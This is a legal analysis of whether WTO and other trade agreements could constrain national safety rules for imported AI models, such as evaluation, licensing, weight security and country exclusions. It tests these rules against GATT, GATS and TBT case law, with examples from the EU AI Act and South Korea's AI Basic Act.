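# Could trade law block national safety requirements on imported AI models?

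## What governments require of foreign AI models, and how a trade challenge works

International trade agreements limit what a government may require of foreign goods and services. The broadest are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members (WTO, *Trading with Intelligence*, 2025). Newer digital trade treaties add commitments about software and data. Since October 2025 the United States has also signed bilateral Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which the partner country makes commitments about its own regulation in return for tariff terms.

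The WTO agreements date mostly from 1994 and do not mention artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to require developers of powerful AI models to test them, report on them and keep them secure. A handful of firms, most of them American or Chinese, build those models. For almost every other country, a safety rule for powerful models is therefore in practice a rule about imports, and a trading partner can challenge it as one.

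Trade law rarely forbids the aim of a national safety requirement, and governments may decide how much danger from AI to tolerate. It restricts how a requirement treats foreign suppliers compared with domestic ones and with each other, and sometimes rules out a requirement if a less restrictive one would have achieved the same aim. Testing and security requirements that apply to all suppliers are fairly easy to defend. A ban on models from named countries is almost certainly unlawful unless an exception applies. If a government loses a WTO case, the ruling does not annul its law.

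### Rules that already reach foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. It applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the basic duties in Article 53: providers must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

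Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or individual arithmetic steps). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" to the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers do the evaluation themselves, and no public body has to approve the model before launch. They may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

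One duty in this part of the Act applies only to providers established outside the EU, which must appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the provision's text.

The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, can also examine the model itself under *Article 92* if the provider's documents leave compliance unclear, or to investigate systemic risk. It can request access to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since July, specifies that access can also include the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it), the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission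 may tell the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open if there is a prima facie finding of infringement. Some of these powers may be open to challenge under treaty clauses that protect source code.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the general-purpose duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An amending law postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date. The enforcement reported so far consists of written questions. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first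 requests for information*. By late November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, market removal and fines to follow the Commission's questions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also applies to systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the EU figure. Operators of systems above that threshold may have to run a risk management plan across the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a notice for American exporters, lists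 state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as further criteria. The Act also set up a national AI safety research institute, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

Korea also requires a foreign operator with no address or office in the country to name a domestic representative if it passes any one of several thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or a million average daily Korean users. Only Anthropic had completed the filing by 7 August, according to 이 (2026), *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, in ZDNet Korea. Google was still supplementing its application and OpenAI had not finished. A bill from May would require foreign firms that have a Korean subsidiary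 to name that subsidiary first.

Korea's penalties are mild compared with Europe's. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching the rules on "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a firm can be fined only after ignoring a corrective order. The ministry is also generally holding back fines and investigations for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Even so, the International Trade Administration advises American companies to treat AI governance as a market-entry issue and settle it before launch.

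China controls entry more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a provider must register a public chatbot with the regulator before launching it. The regulator can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI risk and supervision. These rules have had little trade in American models to restrict, because OpenAI and Anthropic have for years declined to offer their services in mainland China.

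### The example statute

None of these laws contains every feature that a trading partner might attack. An invented one can. Suppose that a country with a single domestic developer of powerful models passes a law for every model trained above a set amount of computing power and offered in its territory. The example statute has four requirements:

1. **Evaluation.** The country's national AI institute tests the model before release, with access to the weights.
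2. **Licence.** Nobody may offer the model without a licence from the regulator.
3. **Weight security.** The developer must protect the weights to a fixed standard wherever it stores them, including abroad, and must admit inspectors.
4. **Country exclusion.** Nobody may offer a model from a country that the government has listed as lacking adequate oversight of AI developers.

Each requirement in the example statute goes somewhat beyond what Europe or Korea does now. The statute makes access to weights routine, whereas the AI Office can ask for them when it has a reason to. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, but the example statute sets a specific standard and requires inspections of data centres in other countries. The licence is closer to Chinese practice. The AI Act has no counterpart to the country list, though several governments have barred the app of the Chinese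 developer DeepSeek from official devices.

The first three requirements apply regardless of where a model comes from. But because only one developer is domestic, nearly all the developers that must pay to comply are foreign. If the domestic developer's largest model falls just below the threshold, the statute binds only foreign developers, even though its text doesn't distinguish by origin.

### Two duties not to discriminate

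All the WTO agreements share two principles. **National treatment** requires governments to treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no worse than like domestic ones. **Most-favoured-nation treatment** requires them to treat those of one foreign country no worse than those of another. Despite its name, it entitles a country only to the best terms that any other country gets, not to better ones.

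National treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment apply to both goods and services. For services, however, a state owes national treatment only in the sectors it has opened in its schedule of commitments, the list that each WTO member attached to the services agreement. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to services generally, except where a member listed an exemption in advance.

"No worse" refers to the chance to compete, which the wording of a rule alone does not settle. South Korea once required small retailers to choose between selling domestic beef and selling imported beef. The restrictions matched on paper, but the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its panels, found a breach in 2000 because most shops stayed with domestic beef and imports lost their outlets to ordinary buyers. It also held that different treatment is not in itself worse treatment, which helps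 the European and Korean rules requiring foreign firms to have a local representative. A domestic firm already has an address where the regulator can reach it, and a representative gives the regulator much the same access to a foreign firm. A Korean ministry official quoted by 이 gave that reason for the rule, describing it as a link between the government and the foreign head office that runs the service. A complainant would have to show that the duty puts foreign firms at a competitive disadvantage, and for a large developer the cost of one representative is small.

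American critics of the AI Act make a broader complaint. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, points out that of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and one is European. Fines rise with worldwide turnover, so a diversified American company could pay on revenue unrelated to AI. (Nagrath cites a 7 percent ceiling, which is the Act's overall maximum; the cap for general-purpose models is 3 percent.) This complaint is weaker as a legal claim than it sounds, because the numbers reflect who builds large models, and the European developer above the threshold has the same duties as the seven Americans. A complainant would need more, such as evidence that the legislature set the threshold to spare a local firm or that the regulator pursues only foreign companies. The example statute,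 with its threshold just above the domestic model, would provide evidence of the legislature's aim.

Most-favoured-nation treatment also covers rules that name no country. Canada used to let certain car makers import vehicles duty-free. The vehicles could formally come from any country, but the eligible firms imported mostly from their own affiliates in a few countries, and in 2000 the Appellate Body found a breach. The example statute's fourth requirement is much easier to challenge because it openly sorts models by country. Two models with the same abilities and test results get opposite decisions because their developers are in different countries.

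The government could reply that the models are not "like" each other because only one is subject to oversight at home, but that argument would probably fail. WTO panels have judged likeness mainly by whether products compete, looking at their physical properties, their uses, what buyers think of them, and how customs classifies them. If customers would switch between two chatbots, that is good evidence that the chatbots are "like" each other. The regulatory difference would matter more later in the case, as a possible justification.

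### How a case runs

Only governments can bring a WTO case. A developer that objects to the example statute has to persuade its own government to act, and that government will weigh the complaint against its other interests with the country concerned. It may also have its own rules on AI models that it doesn't want challenged. The most likely complainants against the fourth requirement are the listed countries. A complainant can challenge a law as written, without waiting for the regulator to refuse a particular model.

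A trade challenge follows the same order whoever brings it. The first step is to establish which agreement applies to an AI model and whether the regulating country has accepted the relevant commitments under it. This is less settled for AI than in most disputes. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the AI Act hard to assess under the WTO agreements because their rules do not suit the new technology. The agreements can still apply to AI, however. The services agreement covers government measures that affect trade in services, whatever technology delivers them, and in 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on sound recordings extended to recordings delivered electronically.

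Next, the complainant has to show that the measure breaches a particular obligation, such as national treatment. If it does, the responding government can invoke an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but the government has to prove that the exception applies. The WTO's agreement on product standards and testing works differently because it builds much of the justification into the test for breach. Remedy is the last question, and it matters only if the measure has failed at every earlier step.

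The country exclusion might well violate most-favoured-nation treatment but still be lawful if an exception covers it. The evaluation requirement might not need an exception. A panel would assess the four requirements separately, so the government could lose on one and keep the other three.

The complainant first requests consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three people. The respondent can block that request only once. Other members can take part as third parties, and the EU and South Korea would have good reason to, since they have their own AI laws to protect. The panel reads written submissions, holds hearings and issues a report. The rules allow it nine months at most, but complicated cases usually take longer, so the AI model that led to the dispute may be off the market before the report appears.

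Either side may appeal, although the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. If neither side appeals, the report goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all members and adopts the report unless every member present agrees not to. The losing government then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, and the usual guideline is at most about 15 months. If it doesn't comply by then, the winner can seek compensation or permission to retaliate against the loser's trade.

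When the panel finds a breach, it recommends that the government bring its measure into conformity with the agreement. The national law stays in force, and developers must keep obeying it, until the legislature or the regulator changes it. For example, the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998 and kept the ban. Developers also usually can't rely on a favourable ruling in a national court. US law bars private parties from challenging government action on the ground that it conflicts with the WTO agreements, and the EU's Court of Justice, with narrow exceptions, refuses to review EU laws for compliance with them.

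## Whether an AI model is a good or a service

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and for services. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds detailed rules on product requirements, standards and testing. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Most people use powerful AI models as a service, sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on a company's servers. A model inside a device or on a disk is part of a good. No WTO panel has ruled on whether model weights that a user downloads are a good or a service.

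The classification matters because the rules for goods are stricter. The TBT Agreement binds every WTO member for all products but does not cover services. Under it, a member can challenge a technical requirement that restricts trade more than necessary, even if the requirement treats all suppliers alike. GATS, the services agreement, is weaker because its national treatment and market access duties apply only in sectors that a member has listed in its schedule.

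Suppose the country with the example statute has scheduled no sector that covers AI models. If models are goods, a foreign government can challenge the evaluation requirement as needlessly burdensome and the licence as a restriction on imports. If they are services, it has few grounds to challenge either. In both cases, it can challenge the country exclusion under most-favoured-nation treatment. So classification matters most for the requirements that apply to all developers.

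### Five ways a model reaches its users

GATS sorts trade in services into four "modes of supply". In mode 1, the service crosses the border, as when an architect emails plans to a foreign client. In mode 2, the customer travels to the supplier's country. In mode 3, the supplier sets up a business in the customer's country, and in mode 4, it sends staff there. Governments made their commitments mode by mode, so the outcome of a case can depend on which mode applies.

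| How the model reaches the user | Agreement most likely to apply | GATS mode |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a device | GATT and TBT Agreement | None for the device; mode 1 for functions that run on servers abroad |
| Sold on a physical medium | GATT and TBT Agreement | None |
| Downloaded as weights | Unsettled, but probably GATS | Mode 1 |
| Reached through an interface on foreign servers | GATS | Mode 1 |
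| Supplied by a local subsidiary | GATS | Mode 3 |

A hospital scanner with a model inside it is imported as a good, so a rule about the model's accuracy applies to a good. If the scanner sends its images to a server abroad for analysis, the analysis is a service.

A bank that keeps its systems offline might buy a model's weights on a drive. Customs officers would classify the drive as a recorded storage device, even though nearly all of the price is for the weights. The WTO Appellate Body's *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) supports treating the drive and weights together as a good. China had argued that its film rules regulated content and services. The Appellate Body replied that the films arrived on physical reels, so a rule about who could import films also determined who could import goods. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual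 Products* discusses critics of that reasoning, who asked whether a paper lottery ticket would then be a good too, or just one element of a gambling service. Weights on a drive differ from a lottery ticket because the bank can run them without further help from the seller, whereas the ticket is worthless without the lottery.

Access through foreign servers is the easiest case. Mode 1 fits it better than mode 2, because the user stays at home and the service comes to them. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on internet betting, the panel found that mode 1 covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet. The United States didn't appeal that point, as Peng notes in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, so the Appellate Body never reviewed it. A complainant might still argue for mode 2 by describing the user as "visiting" a foreign server, because governments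 have generally promised more under that mode.

A local subsidiary counts as a foreign supplier under GATS if a foreign company owns or controls it, so a government can't avoid its commitments by making developers incorporate locally. If the subsidiary only signs the contracts and the model runs abroad, mode 1 (cross-border supply) and mode 3 (commercial presence) may both apply. Coverage under mode 1 could help a developer. Peng reports that about 30 percent of members' market-access commitments for mode 1 have no limitations, compared with 15 percent for mode 3. Negotiators in the early 1990s thought cross-border supply hardly mattered in most service sectors, which may be why they left more of it unrestricted.

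Customers often buy a service that uses AI rather than AI itself. Someone who takes out a policy with a foreign insurer is buying insurance, even if a model decides the claims, and a panel would probably classify the service as insurance. A rule about the model behind a service affects trade in that service, so GATS applies to it, even though the rule concerns how the supplier works rather than what it provides. Governments routinely regulate how service suppliers work. For instance, they license doctors and accountants on their training and methods, since a patient or client often can't judge the result. Soprana (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that GATS applies to AI-specific policies in general, but finds that AI makes both the classification of services and the modes of supply less certain.

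### Downloaded weights

Downloaded weights have much in common with goods. Jha (2026) points out that people can produce, store, possess and sell many digital products, just as they can physical ones. Once downloaded, the file works without the developer's involvement. It would also be odd to treat the same file as a good when it is delivered by courier but as a service when it is downloaded. The international customs nomenclature has a heading for electricity, so a good doesn't have to be something a person can pick up. In a 2021 case about commercial agents, the EU's Court of Justice held that supplying software by download for a fee, with a perpetual licence, can be a sale of goods, though that ruling doesn't bind a WTO panel.

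Customs practice, however, gives this view little support. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It introduced the heading in 2018 with a duty of zero, and has since promised the United States that it will remove such tariff lines. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can be services under GATS, in which case customs duties don't apply. A download also usually comes with a licence to use the software, and the seller keeps its own copy.

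The second half of *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* is relevant to this question. China had opened "sound recording distribution services" to joint ventures with foreign companies, but it barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music online. China argued that its commitment covered only physical recordings. Online music services had started in China in the early 2000s, and in its view other members had to negotiate for access to a new business rather than litigate for it. The IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) quotes the United States' reading that the commitment covered recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product". The Appellate Body agreed with the United States because the words in China's schedule were generic and the meaning of generic words can change over time.

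The Appellate Body therefore readily treated online delivery as a service. But the United States had brought this claim only under GATS, so nobody had to decide whether a music file was also a good. Distribution is a service even when the thing distributed is a good, as when a shop sells shoes.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a general classification of generative AI as goods is "legally and strategically untenable", and analyses national AI rules mainly under GATS, the services agreement. It also describes classification as a strategic choice, because it determines which national rules are lawful. The article's conclusion is convincing for hosted chatbots, where the customer never receives the model, but less so for downloads. Rejecting goods as a *general* classification also doesn't rule out that a particular model, supplied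 in a particular form, is a good. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* goes further and argues that AI blurs the boundary between goods and services so much that the existing agreements are inadequate. That may be a reason to renegotiate them, but a panel would still have to apply the agreements in force. It would probably start with GATS, because few governments treat downloads as goods at the border.

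### When both agreements apply

A panel may not have to choose between the two. In 1993 the American magazine Sports Illustrated began publishing an edition for Canada that combined its American articles with Canadian advertising. Two years later Canada put an 80 percent tax on such "split-run" magazines, as the Los Angeles Times' *WTO Rules on Canada Law on Magazines* reported. Canada calculated the tax on the value of the advertisements. When the United States complained, Canada replied that it was taxing advertising services. It had made no GATS commitments on advertising, so it owed foreign suppliers no national treatment.

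In *Canada – Certain Measures Concerning Periodicals* (1997), Canada warned the WTO Appellate Body that GATT would become a services agreement if it covered every services measure with some indirect effect on goods. The United States answered that, on Canada's view, a government could freely tax medical services that used foreign diagnostic machines. The Appellate Body sided with the United States. It reasoned that articles and advertising both have attributes of a service but together form a physical product, and that the existence of GATS doesn't reduce the scope of GATT. Canada lost under GATT even though it had made no relevant commitments under GATS.

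Later that year, in a dispute over European banana imports, the Appellate Body explained that some measures fall under only GATT or only GATS, and others under both. If a measure concerns a service supplied together with a particular good, a panel can examine the measure's effect on the good under GATT and on the service under GATS.

The example statute covers all five routes. A complainant could challenge its evaluation requirement under the goods rules by pointing to a foreign company that sells servers with a powerful model already installed, even if nearly every other model the statute covers is a hosted service. If the complainant won, the government would have to change the law only as it applies to goods, and could keep the requirement for hosted models.

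Both rulings are limited as precedents for AI models. *Periodicals* involved a physical magazine, and a hosted chatbot has no physical equivalent. Both rulings also concerned GATT. The TBT Agreement expressly excludes services, so a government defending a testing rule under it could rely on an exclusion that Canada did not have.

### Free models with no obvious supplier

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights for free, as DeepSeek has done with its main models. People who use such an open-weight model may never deal with its developer, and they can pass copies to each other.

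A free model can still fall under trade law. GATT's national treatment rule covers laws that affect a product's distribution and use, as well as its sale. GATS defines the supply of a service to include its production, distribution and delivery, and its definition of a legal person includes non-profit organisations. Many developers of free models also sell access to a hosted version, and a ban on the model would damage that business.

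The supplier of an open-weight model is harder to identify. If a developer uploads weights to a foreign hosting platform, the platform supplies a service across the border, and a government could require it to check that the model has a licence. When users then copy the file from each other, nobody is supplying anything across the border in the ordinary sense. If a domestic cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to the model, the supplier is domestic, so a rule that burdens that company is hard to attack as bad treatment of a foreign supplier. The developer's government would do better to argue that the weights are a good, because GATT protects a foreign product regardless of who sells or uses it. Whether downloaded weights are goods could therefore decide a case about open-weight models, but the question would hardly come up in a case about a hosted chatbot.

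The example statute suits open-weight models badly. The national institute can easily evaluate them because it can download the weights. But a developer with no interest in the country's market may never apply for a licence, and the licence requirement then works as a ban. The requirement to protect weights to a fixed standard excludes every open-weight model, foreign or domestic, because a developer cannot protect weights it has published. If the domestic developer keeps its weights secret and several foreign rivals publish theirs, a complainant would argue that this requirement discriminates in practice.

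Winning such a case might not be worth much. A WTO member can bring a complaint without first proving lost sales, but any retaliation must be equivalent to the trade harm it has suffered. Arbitrators would struggle to value free downloads that never happened, so they would base most of the calculation on lost sales of hosted access.

### The moratorium on customs duties

A WTO commitment that seemed to offer a possible answer lapsed after the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Members had pledged in 1998 not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they had renewed the pledge since, usually at their ministerial conferences. In Yaoundé, Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years and the United States until the end of 2030. The chair announced that "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce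 Tariff Ban* (2026). Türkiye said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council made no decision when it met in October, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Smaller groups have made the pledge among themselves. The United States and 18 other members formed one such group, as described in Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*, and it had 23 members by May. A second, overlapping group of 67 members has adopted an Agreement on Electronic Commerce with a lasting ban on these duties. The wider membership has not accepted that text as a WTO agreement. In October the United States disputed the director-general's authority to act as the agreement's depositary, while the EU defended that authority, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform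 schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

The moratorium never settled classification because members never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" was. Jose describes three readings of the pledge. The narrowest covered only the signal, so a government could still tax the content. A middle reading covered products once sold in physical form, such as films, books and software, and left digital services to GATS. Downloaded weights would fit that reading fairly well, but a hosted chatbot would not. The broadest reading covered everything sent electronically, and its supporters argued that sorting transmissions into goods and services was unlikely to work. In 1998 members also asked the goods council and the services council to study electronic commerce, but neither resolved the question.

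Even a clear definition would have had limited force in a dispute, because members adopted the moratorium as a political declaration outside the agreements that WTO panels enforce. The moratorium also covered only customs duties, so a government could require tests or licences for foreign models while it was in force, and its expiry did not affect those requirements.

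## When a technical requirement breaches the agreement on technical barriers

Suppose a foreign company sells servers with a powerful model installed, so that the TBT Agreement applies. The example statute requires a test of that model, so the regulator must set a pass mark. Say it prohibits anyone from offering a model that gives a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. This capability limit is a rule about the product's characteristics, which the agreement treats separately from testing procedures. The exporter's government could challenge the limit on three main grounds: that it discriminates against imports (Article 2.1), restricts trade more than necessary (Article 2.2), or ignores an international standard (Article 2.4).

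The complainant has to make the initial case on each ground. Under Article 2.2, it must prove that the rule is stricter than necessary, whereas under GATT's general exceptions the government defending the rule would have to prove that it is necessary. Evidence about the dangers of AI models is often limited, so which side bears the burden of proof could decide a close case.

### What counts as a technical regulation

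A technical regulation is a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics or on related ways of making it. The Appellate Body turned that definition into a three-part test in *EC – Asbestos* (2001) and applied it again in *EC – Sardines* (2002). (EC is the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO.) The rule must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, lay down one or more characteristics of the product, and be mandatory.

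In the asbestos case, Canada, an asbestos exporter, challenged a 1996 French decree that banned asbestos and products containing it, with a few exceptions. The panel thought that a ban did not describe a product and so fell outside the TBT Agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a rule that no product may contain asbestos fibres requires all products to have a certain characteristic, stated negatively. The decree also didn't need to name each product it covered to count as a technical regulation. The Appellate Body added that a ban on raw asbestos fibres alone might not have been one.

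The capability limit has the same negative form, since it states something a model must not be able to do. It applies to an identifiable group, models trained above a set amount of computing power, and nobody may sell one that fails the requirement. The country exclusion is different because it describes no feature of the model. In 2014 the Appellate Body held that the EU's ban on seal products was not a technical regulation, since it depended mainly on who had hunted the seals and why. A listed country would therefore do better to challenge the exclusion under GATT.

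One objection is that a model's abilities are less fixed than the composition of a brake lining, since they vary with the prompt, the tools the user connects and any further training. 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, argues that the TBT Agreement assumes tangible goods with static features, which AI does not fit. But flammability also varies with conditions, and regulators handle this by specifying test conditions. Panels have also read "characteristic" broadly. In 2024 the panel in Malaysia's case against EU limits on palm oil fuel treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel, although this depends on where the fuel comes from. A measurable ability is easier to treat as a characteristic because it belongs to the model itself.

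*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) argues that the EU's AI Act passes all three parts of the test. The Act's design supports that reading. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) calls it essentially product safety legislation, and Sekine notes that the EU chose to treat AI systems as products. Both points would make it awkward for the EU to argue that its rules on AI built into goods are unrelated to product characteristics, though neither settles whether a hosted chatbot is a good under WTO rules.

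### Which models are "like" each other

Article 2.1 applies national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment to technical regulations. According to the legal scholar Du, the Appellate Body first clarified the article's national treatment duty in three disputes decided in 2012. A panel identifies the domestic products that are "like" the imports, then asks whether the rule damages the imports' chance to compete with them.

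Whether two products are "like" depends on the competition between them, so a product's danger matters only if it affects what people buy. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body said that a fibre's cancer risk bears on both its physical properties and its buyers' preferences. A manufacturer that buys the fibre must consider its own customers' fears, and may have to pay if they fall ill. It was therefore not obvious that asbestos and its safer substitutes were like products.

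That reasoning may help less with AI. A bank that wants a model to draft letters to customers has little reason to care whether the model could also help someone design a pathogen. Two models with very different abilities in biology may therefore be close competitors, and a panel could well find them like products. The panel might decide differently if the law made the bank liable for misuse of the model it had installed. A small model that runs on a phone and a model that can carry out a week-long software project are probably not like products, even though they share a technology, because few customers would swap one for the other.

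Soprana finds likeness hard to determine for AI. Customs classification is little help when there is no tariff heading for models. Developers also update models, and can sell the same weights to one customer with strong safeguards and to another with none. The main evidence left is which models customers switch between.

*US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012) shows how this stage works. In 2009 Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, cherry and chocolate to discourage young people from smoking, but it exempted menthol. Nearly all clove cigarettes sold in the United States were imported, mainly from Indonesia, while American firms made most of the menthol cigarettes, which had about a quarter of the market. The Appellate Body agreed with Indonesia that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products. It then compared the group of imported like products with the group of domestic like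 products, and found that the ban had fallen mostly on the imports.

Because the test compares groups of models, a foreign developer can't win a complaint just by finding one domestic model that the regulator treats better.

### Harm that a legitimate distinction explains

The TBT Agreement has no list of general exceptions like GATT's, so if every rule that hurt imports more than domestic goods were a breach, governments could not defend many ordinary safety rules. The Appellate Body therefore added a second step, under which harm to imports does not breach Article 2.1 if it "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". The distinction must be even-handed in both design and application. Once a complainant has shown harm and given reasons to doubt that the rule is even-handed, the government has to explain the distinction.

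The United States could not justify exempting menthol cigarettes. It argued that banning them would burden the health system with many smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that smokers are addicted to nicotine, and that ordinary cigarettes would still be on sale. Menthol also hides the harshness of tobacco, as clove does, so menthol and clove cigarettes appealed to young people for the same reason. The United States lost, kept menthol cigarettes legal, and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

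*US – Tuna II (Mexico)* (2012) concerned American rules for labelling tinned tuna "dolphin-safe". In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and Mexico's fleet caught them by chasing and encircling the dolphins. The rules denied the label to tuna caught this way. Shops could legally sell tuna without the label, but the Appellate Body treated the rules as mandatory because nobody could call tuna dolphin-safe on any other terms. If a government controls every use of a "tested safe" mark for AI models, its rules could also count as mandatory, even if companies can legally sell models without the mark.

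The WTO Appellate Body accepted that chasing dolphins harms them. It objected that other fishing methods in other oceans also kill dolphins, yet the United States did not require boats there to certify that no dolphin had died. The rule was therefore stricter on Mexico's fleet than on fleets that posed similar dangers elsewhere. The United States amended the rule in 2013, but in 2015 the Appellate Body found that it still discriminated. The United States won in December 2018, only after revising the rule again to match the paperwork more closely to the risk in each fishery.

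The dolphin-safe label survived in the end because the United States extended its controls to other fisheries, without having to give up its protection of dolphins. For an AI regulator, the equivalent is to show that the same duties apply to domestic models that pose the same danger.

### A threshold just above the domestic model

Suppose the example statute applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Eleven models on the market meet this threshold, and all of them are foreign. Three other foreign models fall below it, as does the only domestic model, which was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Customers see all fifteen as competing products. Compliance costs $5 million per model and delays each release by three months.

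The first step goes against the government because the statute burdens 11 of 14 imported models (79 percent) and none of the domestic ones. The domestic developer also saves $5 million and reaches the market three months sooner. The case then depends on whether the threshold is a legitimate distinction.

The domestic model is at 90 percent of the threshold. In an early and widely used estimate, a model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the computing power used to train it. By that estimate, a model exactly at the threshold would have an error only about half a percent lower than the domestic model's. Every numerical limit has something just below it, so this small difference matters less than the positions of the other models. If the smallest of the eleven used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the government could have put the threshold anywhere in a wide gap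 without changing which models it covered, and a round number in that gap is easy to defend. If two of the eleven used 1.1 × 10²⁶, the threshold separates nearly equal models, and the government needs a better reason for putting it there.

Test results would be the best evidence. The national institute could give the twelve largest models the same set of tasks related to biological weapons. If the eleven foreign models solved between 55 and 80 percent of the tasks and the domestic model solved 20 percent, the threshold would separate dangerous models from a less dangerous one. If the domestic model solved 60 percent and four of the foreign models solved fewer, the statute would burden four imports that are safer than the domestic model it exempts, which would look very much like the menthol exemption.

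How the threshold was chosen matters too. South Korea also uses 10²⁶, so a regulator that took the figure from Korean law before the domestic model existed could defend it well. The defence would be weak if the bill had started with the EU's figure of 10²⁵, which the domestic model exceeds ninefold, and the legislature had raised it after the developer complained. A complainant doesn't have to prove a protectionist motive, but that history would make any technical explanation for the threshold hard to believe.

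Even a well-chosen threshold can become unlawful as the facts change. The EU's palm oil rules set a similar threshold. They phase out support for biofuels from crops whose expansion tends to destroy forests and other carbon-rich land, and one criterion was whether more than 10 percent of a crop's expansion took place on such land. In the EU's data, the share was 8 percent for soy and 45 percent for palm oil, and only palm oil met all the criteria. In Malaysia's case, the panel accepted that a government may distinguish between crops by this risk. But it found that the EU had breached Article 2.1, because the EU had not reviewed its data on time and its scheme for exempting low-risk palm oil had defects. The panel on Indonesia's parallel complaint reached broadly similar conclusions in 2025.

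A compute threshold would go out of date faster than data on palm oil. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power, and they can improve a model after its main training run. A statute that fixed the threshold at 10²⁶ and never revisited it could eventually exempt models as dangerous as those it was written for. Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also requires governments to regulate by performance rather than by design or description, wherever appropriate. The limit on help with biological weapons is a performance rule. The compute figure is easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to test than as a measure of danger.

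### Whether a rule is stricter than it needs to be

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than they need to in order to achieve a "legitimate objective". How much restriction is necessary depends partly on the dangers that would follow if the objective weren't met. Legitimate objectives include human health or safety and national security, so the capability limit's aim clearly qualifies. A panel considers how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences would be if the aim weren't met. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives that the complainant proposes. An alternative counts only if it is less restrictive, reasonably available, and as effective as the original.

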